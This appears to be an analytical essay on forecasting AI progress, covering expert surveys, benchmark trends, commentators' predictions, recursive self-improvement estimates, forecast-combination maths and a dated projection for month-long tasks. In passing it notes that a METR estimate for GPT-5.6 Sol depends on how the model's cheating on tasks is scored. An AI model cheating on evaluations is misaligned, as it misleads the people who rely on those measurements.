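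The 56-year gap is hard to explain by what the researchers believe about technology. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap, but suggests that differences in the definitions and questions contributed. A reader who sees only one of the two dates could mistake it for the researchers' settled view.

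In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar found an even clearer inconsistency in the 2022 tournament. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. They gave a 3.8% chance that this would happen by 2070 when the question called it "transformative AI". AI experts gave 5% and 15% respectively. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so the label must have changed people's answers.

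Forecasts can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this figure simply as the probability of the rapid scenario and corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario might still think that scenario very unlikely.

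The institute's AGI date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. An expert with these numbers would reach a 50% chance overall around 2057, when the conditional probability would be about 62.5%.

Differences in definition don't explain all of the spread. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than one that requires machines to do every task, but its panelists gave a later date than the AI Impacts researchers. The choice of respondents also matters. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10% answered. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI Digest's forecasters answered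 a nearly identical question with a date 12 years earlier than the AI Impacts researchers did.

### Revisions to the long-range dates

Forecasters' revisions give some evidence about their accuracy before the outcome is known. The median AI Impacts forecast for when machines would be better than humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a group has been reacting too slowly. This is modest evidence, because there were only three revisions and different researchers answered each time.

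Other dates have moved later or stayed still. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later over 2025, but by early 2026 it was moving them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In October 2022, Metaculus users' median for a weaker form of general AI was 2028. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions still showed August 2028.

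*AI 2027* has since made its dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps political guesses out of a technical forecast but makes it harder to score. If a government slows AI down and the milestone comes late, the condition will have failed and nobody will know whether the date was right.

Parts of a long-range forecast can sometimes be checked early. In 2020 Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, with a median of 2050. A later review by another writer, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the review puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, training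 would become 240 times more efficient at the higher rate, compared with four times at hers. She based the 30% figure mainly on one paper about an older image-recognition task, where much of the easy progress had already happened. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Who did best, and on what

People who followed AI closely made the most accurate forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between groups. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest's forecasters predicted a median score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was right. Months later, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists predicted a score below 32% for the end of 2026.

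One explanation is that AI Digest's forecasters knew the recent trend better. Another is that they expected everything to move fast, in a year when benchmarks did. Evidence from within the survey favours the first explanation, since those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored no better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that its own staff, who expect fast progress, did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

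Todd's account of his own errors shows how a forecaster can fail to follow the trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress on a logarithmic scale would have taken it from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes.

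Epoch AI attributes the less accurate forecasts of AI's effects partly to a lack of good data to extrapolate. This explains the forecasts of risk levels and public concern better than the forecasts of revenue. Forecasters had past revenue figures, and many extrapolated growth of two- or threefold a year, but the growth rate jumped. Better data would have corrected their starting point but would not have helped them predict the jump.

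Politics and culture have been even harder to forecast. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including one for the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the misses, including two events that Kokotajlo expected later than they happened. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but he became well known partly because of it, and most of the many predictions other people made in 2021 are never graded.

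Accuracy over a year is also weak evidence of accuracy over decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Among AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected human-level machines early scored about the same as those who expected them late. Some of the latter group expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly but think the scores mean less.

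### Which questions get asked

The record covers only the questions that organisers chose to ask. Organisers need a quantity that somebody already measures and that could change within a year or two, so they often choose benchmarks. They have little reason to ask about a benchmark that AI has already saturated, and companies train their models to improve on well-known ones. Success on such questions may therefore overstate how well a forecaster would predict AI's usefulness in an ordinary office.

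Counting errors before a forecast's deadline also turns up too many underestimates. If a forecaster expects 14% by the end of 2026 and a model scores 33% in January, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast of 90% can't be called too high until the year is over. Todd's October list has this problem. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high, could not yet count as an error. The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids the problem because all its questions had reached their deadline. Its forecasters overestimated some quantities and underestimated others.

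The record does not yet include questions with distant deadlines. The next large group from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

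## When should an opinion or an argument count against a trend?

Most of what people publish about the future of AI never becomes a question in a forecasting contest, and some of it contradicts the measured trends. A reader can treat an opinion piece as testimony, believing a claim because of who makes it, or as argument, believing it because of the reasons given. How much weight testimony deserves depends on the author's knowledge, honesty and record. An argument depends on its premises, so a reader who can check those doesn't need to know who wrote it.

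### Four predictions and what happened

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that within 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of ...", a prediction that can hardly fail because he said only that it "may" happen. After six months the industry as a whole was far from 90%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. Anthropic itself seems to have taken longer than he predicted. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a mid-2026 report from the company that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so a defender could count only the fastest teams. He was right about the direction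 but too early by a year or more.

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's chart and predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February at 50% success, but every time horizon METR had published by May for 80% success was under four hours. METR's headline figure uses 50%, so it is fair to count the prediction as correct, though few employers would say that a worker who fails half the time can do the job. Because Schrittwieser was extrapolating, his success is at least as much evidence for the trend as for his judgement.

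The other two predictions were on the slow side. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. His highest figure is at the bottom of METR's November range for Anthropic, which was 1.3 to 3, with an estimate of about 2. But that estimate covers only one company. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methodological choices and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic but may have been nearly right for the field as a whole.

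The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known prediction of slow AI progress in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). Deep learning is the method behind today's AI, in which large networks learn patterns from data. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3, as a reader pointed out on Marcus's newsletter. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and nobody can judge yet whether that claim is right.

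Marcus could also point out that developers have added more than scale since 2022. He wanted to combine neural networks with step-by-step manipulation of symbols, and much of the later growth in time horizons came from written reasoning and tools. But time horizons have also kept growing since 2019 for models that must answer without written reasoning, so even those models did not hit a wall in 2022.

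### Why commentators' records are hard to score

Many predictions contain words, such as "maybe", that nobody can turn into a number. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said of one project that "in the next year probably … maybe half the development" would be done by AI, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). A commentator who says "maybe" ten times and is right three times is perfectly calibrated if the word means 30%, but poorly calibrated if it means 70%.

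Other predictions have no date. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that he had anticipated this in 2012. Someone who repeats an undated warning will seem to have foreseen a slowdown whenever it comes.

People also tend to remember their opponents' mistakes. Marcus's 2022 essay begins with a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he advised people to stop training them. Marcus wrote that, as of 2022, not one radiologist had lost a job to it. Hinton's prediction was badly wrong, even if reading scans well is easier than replacing the people who read them. But Marcus chose the example because it was wrong, and his critics choose the 2022 essay for the same reason,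 so neither example shows how often either man is right.

Both sides have something to gain. Amodei's company sells coding tools and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus's reputation rests largely on one thesis. A claim that either man would be expected to make whether or not it were true has a likelihood ratio near 1. Statements that go against a speaker's interest or habits are more informative. Ramez Naam, for example, is a technology optimist who predicted the solar power boom early, so his doubts about runaway AI deserve more weight than those of someone who doubts every technology.

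An outside check can also raise the ratio. Readers who revised their forecasts after METR's November report on Anthropic may have been reasonable, though thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI companies had been telling them the same thing for months. To use invented numbers, suppose a company would announce fast internal progress 90% of the time if it were real and 70% of the time if it were not. The ratio is about 1.3. If outside evaluators would report it 80% of the time when real and 20% when not, the ratio is 4. METR's independence had limits, since Anthropic could redact the report, and Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Most readers therefore still have to take METR's conclusion on trust, though METR has less stake in it than Anthropic does.

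### Tasks that have no trend yet

Extrapolation needs past measurements that show a trend, and when every model scores close to zero on a task, there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, treats this as the main limit of extrapolation, though he accepts that the method often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he prefers to reason from how difficult they are, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks.

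His evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 paper on automation, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out as rules. Neural networks then learned to do many tasks without anyone writing the rules. Later that decade, economists described AI as a way to make predictions cheaply, and developers then built systems that write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

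Erdil finds the same mistake in an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation has these steps:

1. Language models could take over tasks that account for about 20% of wages.
2. Automation would pay for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the total.
3. It would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%, which makes them 17.6% more productive.
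4. The overall gain is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8% (Acemoglu's own figure is slightly lower).

Erdil considers this a fair estimate for better versions of existing models. But the 20% describes what models from around 2023 could do, and the calculation keeps it fixed for a decade. If the share rose to 60%, the same arithmetic would give 2.4%.

As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do everything people do. He assumes that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a person has used about 10^24 by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs passed that number around 2023. On this view, developers still lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits mean that this can't have taken more than about 10^45 operations. AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far in their own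 search. Erdil assumes that the total they need is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between what they have used and 10^45. He expects their total to grow 1,000-fold, or by three powers of ten, by 2030. Starting from 10^30, this gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but he thinks the true chance is higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

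This reasoning depends on trends more than it appears to, because the 1,000-fold growth is an extrapolation. The rest of it assumes that the probability is spread evenly over 15 powers of ten, which no evidence supports or contradicts.

Erdil's examples count against arguments as much as against trends. Frey and Osborne reasoned from a mechanism, the way programmers instruct computers, rather than from a measured series, and they were wrong about the mechanism. Erdil's list shows that people underestimate new kinds of ability, but he has no comparable list of predictions from first principles that came true. He mentions Ray Kurzweil's famous 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, but it isn't due yet, and it also relied on Moore's law, which is itself a trend.

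Forecasters have also predicted progress from low starting scores better than he might expect. Even the AI Digest respondents who knew only of a best score of 2% on FrontierMath gave a median forecast that was only about 30% too low.

Still, Erdil was probably right about which tasks AI would master early. He argued that scientific reasoning would be more exposed to automation than a well-known 2023 study implied, because evolution has had far less time to make people efficient at reasoning than at seeing and moving. Mathematics has since been one of the fields where AI has improved fastest. A series of zero scores on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI will stay unable to do the task, and a good argument about the task's difficulty can outweigh it.

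### What an argument needs

Someone can always find a reason why a trend is about to end, so an argument should count against a trend only if it is more likely to apply just before a break than in an ordinary year. Suppose people could make a certain argument in nine years out of ten, whether or not a break was near. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so hearing it this year should change nothing. Suppose another argument would apply in only one ordinary year in ten, but in six out of ten years just before a break. Its likelihood ratio is 6, so hearing it should make a break seem more likely.

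That suggests asking the following about any argument that a trend will bend:

1. Does it name a mechanism?
2. Does it say when the mechanism will act, and what people would see first?
3. Would it have wrongly predicted a break in the past?

Marcus bases his argument on a mechanism: networks recognise patterns, so they do badly on anything that differs from their training data. But he gives no date, and he had made much the same argument in 2012 and 2018, before some of the largest improvements in the field. His argument should count for little against a measured trend, even though many of the errors he described were real.

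The third question is easy to cheat on because anyone with hindsight can add a condition that makes an argument fit the past, just as a curve with enough adjustable constants fits any data. An argument is safer to rely on if somebody wrote it down before the years used to check it.

### Shortages of money, power, chips and data

AI has improved while its inputs have grown exponentially, and those inputs can run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this growth. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of the leading companies grows two- to threefold.

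The limit on spending is the easiest to put a date on. Suppose the world spends 1% of its economic output on computing for AI, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. For capacity to grow 3.3-fold a year, spending must grow about 2.4-fold. Spending would then reach 10% of world output in under three years and all of it in about five and a half. The 1% is only an assumption, but halving it would delay these dates by less than a year. Growth in computing must therefore slow within several years unless chips get cheaper much faster or AI makes the world much richer.

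Signs of this would appear in budgets, building projects and prices before they appeared in test scores, and some have already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition in America led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI's rise to that of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because computers and modems were already in place. Growth that draws on an existing stock slows when the stock runs out. Prices are harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price of computing would also rise if algorithms were improving quickly, since each chip could then do more valuable work.

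A shortage of computing would probably slow the trend without stopping it. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in computing, that makes "effective" computing grow 13.5-fold a year. If computing stopped growing and algorithms improved as before, effective computing would still triple each year, which is 42% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of time horizons slowed in the same proportion, a doubling time of four months would become nine or ten months.

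The slowdown could be worse, because algorithms may not keep improving as they have. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computing power to use them, so progress would stop once computing power stopped growing.

Arguments that AI progress will stall because an input is scarce have a mixed record. The growth in computing power that OpenAI described in 2018 did slow, as its cost suggested it would, yet AI systems kept improving. In early 2024, as Todd recalls, people were saying that training on ever more text had stopped yielding progress, just when the faster trend in Epoch AI's index began. Developers had found another use for their computing power in reasoning models. A shortage of one input is good evidence that growth in that input will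 slow, but anyone predicting that AI abilities will stall must also show that developers have no substitute.

The argument about data comes closest to counting against a trend. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics and code, an AI can write its own problems, keep the answers that a program confirms, and train on them. This is harder for work whose quality only experience reveals, so the supply of good examples may limit progress there. If so, the first sign would be a growing gap between AI performance on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that it can't. METR's November update found weaker results on work that calls for judgement, which is consistent with the argument, but a single comparison doesn't show that the gap is growing.

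### Training towards the measure

Developers may also cause the gap. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If companies train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, scores will rise faster than usefulness. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this to the hope that AI will soon do its own research. He argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce an AI that outdoes people at everything.

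Cunningham and colleagues build the same idea into their model by separating "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones, for example because data for broad abilities are scarce.

Under this argument, the line on METR's chart could stay straight but become less informative, so another point on the line can't refute the argument. Better evidence would come from tests that developers have never seen and from records of ordinary work. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam uses such records from OpenAI for the first seven months of 2026. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of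 the horizon Naam infers from the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

If that gap stayed the same, usefulness would only lag behind the scores. A growing gap would matter more, and OpenAI's records give mixed evidence of one. The 80% horizon was about the same in July as over the whole period, which suggests that the gap grew. But the models' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. They seem to have got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

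Language models mastered the reading test long before they were useful, so a warning based on Goodhart's law would have been correct. Because developers always have a reason to train for well-known tests, the law is always a good reason to be cautious about inferring usefulness from scores, but it gives little reason to expect the trend in scores to break in any particular year.

### AI that speeds up its own development

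Feedback from AI to AI research would bend the trend upwards. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, and those produce better models. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for everything from AI helping its makers at all to AI replacing them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question. If staff and computing power stopped growing, would progress still get faster and faster? They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires:

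return to research × research gain per unit of ability × ability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate that ability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

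One estimate of how close the companies are compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points higher. At the earlier date, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. If the speedup rose from none to fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

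Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The table shows how much depends on that figure. The lower figures are the two ends of the range from METR's survey of technical workers, which was about the value of their work.

| Assumed speed-up of research over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 is needed) | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
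| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. The last row falls within that range, so his disagreement with the more worrying estimate may come largely from how much to trust workers' reports of their own speed. METR's first coding trial gave good reason to distrust such reports, which favours the lower rows.

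Other input values could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold. The return to research would then be 2.1, and a fourfold speed-up would put the loop at 1.2, above the threshold. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that quickly, the return to research is lower than assumed. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

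A loop below the threshold could still make progress much faster without causing runaway growth. At a strength of 0.56, a first improvement leads to a second one 0.56 times as large, then a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, all the improvements add up to 2.3 times the first.

Anthropic has published several measurements of its own. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart also shows AI leading or sharing in more than 90% of the work but completing none of it entirely by itself. Anthropic gains little by publishing that last finding, so it is more credible than the others. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than the company's human researchers 64% of the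 time, against 50% for its 2025 models.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recalls that Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's November report contradicted this, at least for Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the new model were less than about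 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5. But these were informal polls, and faster work by staff doesn't speed up the experiments they have to wait for.

The main argument against a runaway loop is diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing by 45%, and even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 50%. A burst of fast progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

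Economists have found that steady progress in other industries has needed ever more research. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the same pattern in AI, with each unit of progress taking more resources than the last. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions on both sides are less reliable than most people realise, and they recommend experiments.

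The feedback argument does fairly well by the test above. It specifies a mechanism and predicts that progress will speed up before the growth of computing does. METR has now reported this at one company. The argument would not have raised false alarms in the 2010s, because AI contributed almost nothing to AI research then and the formula would have put the strength of the loop near zero. It can't yet provide a date, because nobody has measured the middle factor well. A company could measure it by randomly giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under the paper's assumptions the teams with the newer model would have to be about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

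## How should trend data, forecasts and arguments be combined?

Suppose a trend and a panel of forecasters give different dates for the same milestone. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out which date between the two has the smallest expected error. Their rule uses the typical error of each estimate, s1 and s2, and the correlation r between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. It assumes that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too early or too late.

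If the first estimate gets a weight of w and the second gets the rest, the combination has this mean squared error:

w² s1² + (1 − w)² s2² + 2w(1 − w) r s1 s2

The weight that makes it smallest is:

weight on the first estimate = (s2² − r s1 s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 r s1 s2)

Suppose the trend has a typical error of one year and the panel has one of two years. If their errors are uncorrelated, the trend should get 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, of the weight. Including the panel cuts the typical error from 1 year to 0.89, even though the panel is much less accurate, because its errors sometimes cancel the trend's. If the correlation is 0.5, the trend should get (4 − 1)/(1 + 4 − 2), or 100%, of the weight, and the panel none.

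| Correlation between errors | Weight on the trend | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.89 years |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.97 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 133% | 0.89 years |

To see why the panel gets no weight when the correlation is 0.5, suppose the panelists copy the trend's date and then move it earlier or later at random. The panel's error is then the trend's error plus unrelated noise, so the two errors have a covariance of s1². Dividing by s1 × s2 gives a correlation of s1/s2, which here is 1/2. Anyone who has seen the trend would learn nothing more from this panel, so a forecast should get no weight alongside trend data when r = s1/s2.

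Above that point the formula gives the panel a negative weight. This makes sense if the panel exaggerates the trend's errors, since moving the estimate away from the panel's date then corrects them. Using a negative weight would be justified only if the correlation were very well measured.

### Double counting

A reader who wrongly treats the copying panel as independent will give it 20% of the weight and expect a typical error of 0.89 years. The typical error will actually be 1.06 years, which is worse than using the trend alone. Double counting therefore makes an estimate less accurate while giving the reader more confidence in it.

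Collecting more sources doesn't solve this. If forecasts are equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of them is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues treats surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, so it takes their common shift towards earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal. But it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. It adds that the companies investing most in AI often predict AGI soonest. Their spending and their predictions may reflect the same belief, in which case they are not two separate pieces of evidence.

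### Why guessed weights can do worse than an average

The condition r = s1/s2 seldom holds exactly, and it would be hard to tell if it did. Suppose a trend and a panel had both answered ten past questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The 95% range for the true correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. With errors of one year for the trend and two years for the panel, the best weight on the trend would then be between 76% and 146%. For long time horizons, nobody has even ten such questions with known answers.

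Panelists may also know about a coming break in the trend, such as one caused by a planned law or a chip shortage, that past measurements can't show. This makes their errors less correlated with those of a trend extrapolation, so even a panel with larger errors than the extrapolation can deserve some weight.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how much a guessed weight can affect the result. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the just under 20 hours given by the long-run trend. Two weeks later, METR published the 89-day doubling time, which would have given about 115 hours. On a logarithmic scale, her median gave the faster rate only about an eighth of the weight, and even her 80th percentile was around 40 hours.

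Economists have far more past forecasts to work with, but they still struggle to estimate good weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, reports that a simple average often beats more complicated weighting. One explanation is that a simple average avoids mistakes in estimating errors and correlations. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes evidence that equal weights can be closer to the best weights than estimated ones are, and names structural breaks as another likely cause. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the Bates and Granger weights as performing poorly in practice.

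Some evidence supports weighting forecasts unequally. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two did better than a simple average. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that noise in the underlying forecasts can easily hide the effect of different weights, so a comparison may miss a real advantage.

A simple average works best when the sources are about equally good. If the panel's typical error were 1.2 years instead of 2, and unrelated to the trend's, the best weight on the trend would be 59%, and using 50% would increase the error by less than 2%. With a panel error of 2 years, equal weights give a typical error of 1.12 years, which is worse than the trend alone. Averaging is therefore a sensible way to combine several similar panels, but a poor way to combine a trend with a panel that has a clearly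 worse record on the same kind of question.

### When will AI complete a month's work?

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. When will an AI system complete software tasks of that length half the time?

The starting point is the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, so the date depends heavily on the doubling time:

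| Doubling time | Measurements behind it | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | June 2027 |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, on METR's older tasks | October 2027 |
| 197 days | Models since 2019 | January 2028 |

The second and third rows cover the same period, but METR got different rates because it had changed the tasks and the software for running them. Those changes alone move the date by almost four months. In its original 2025 paper, METR used a doubling time of six to seven months and extrapolated to the same milestone in 2030. Horizons have since grown faster, so even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date about two years earlier.

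A newer starting point would be better if it were reliable. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't reliable, because it depends so much on how one scores the model's cheating. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer tasks, though according to its full title, the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". A forecast that starts from a horizon on those tasks should also use their doubling time. Each doubling of the starting horizon makes the forecast date one doubling time earlier.

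The 131-day rate is a reasonable middle choice. It gives some weight to the change in training methods without relying entirely on the most recent models, and it puts the milestone in June 2027.

#### The range around the trend

The starting horizon is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the 131-day rate, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 again gives June 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours gives November 2027, and starting from 60.6 hours gives August 2026.

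The longest tasks in METR's older task suite take about 30 hours, which is two and a half doublings short of a month of work. An AI system may therefore have already passed the milestone without the suite being able to detect it, and AI may be able to do such work months before anyone can demonstrate it.

A rough estimate can treat the four dates in the table as covering 80% of the uncertainty about the rate, and the dates from Opus 4.6's interval as covering 95% of the uncertainty about the start. Together they give a typical error of about six months. Real errors in the technology cost records were larger than the plain formula predicted, and nobody knows how much harder tasks become for AI beyond 30 hours. Doubling the typical error to a year allows for both, but the factor of two is a guess.

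#### Adding a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a related question about when AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 2028. For the recent models in Metavert's table, the 50% horizon is 5 to 10 times the 80% horizon, so an eight-hour horizon at 80% corresponds to 43 to 82 hours at 50%. Reaching a one-month horizon at 50% would take one to two more doublings.

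The superforecasters also expected an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. To reach eight hours by the middle of 2028, the horizon would then have to double about every 15 months. At that pace, the month-long milestone would come around spring 2030, almost three years later than the trend implies.

If the panel has a typical error of two years, the weights in the first table apply. If its errors are unrelated to the trend's, the panel gets 20% of the weight and moves the date from June 2027 to about January 2028. With a correlation of 0.25, the date moves only to about the end of October 2027, and with a correlation of 0.5 it doesn't move at all. The panelists were predicting METR's own measure, so they must share some of the trend's errors. But they also expected growth to slow down, so they weren't simply copying the trend. A correlation of 0.25 is a plausible guess.

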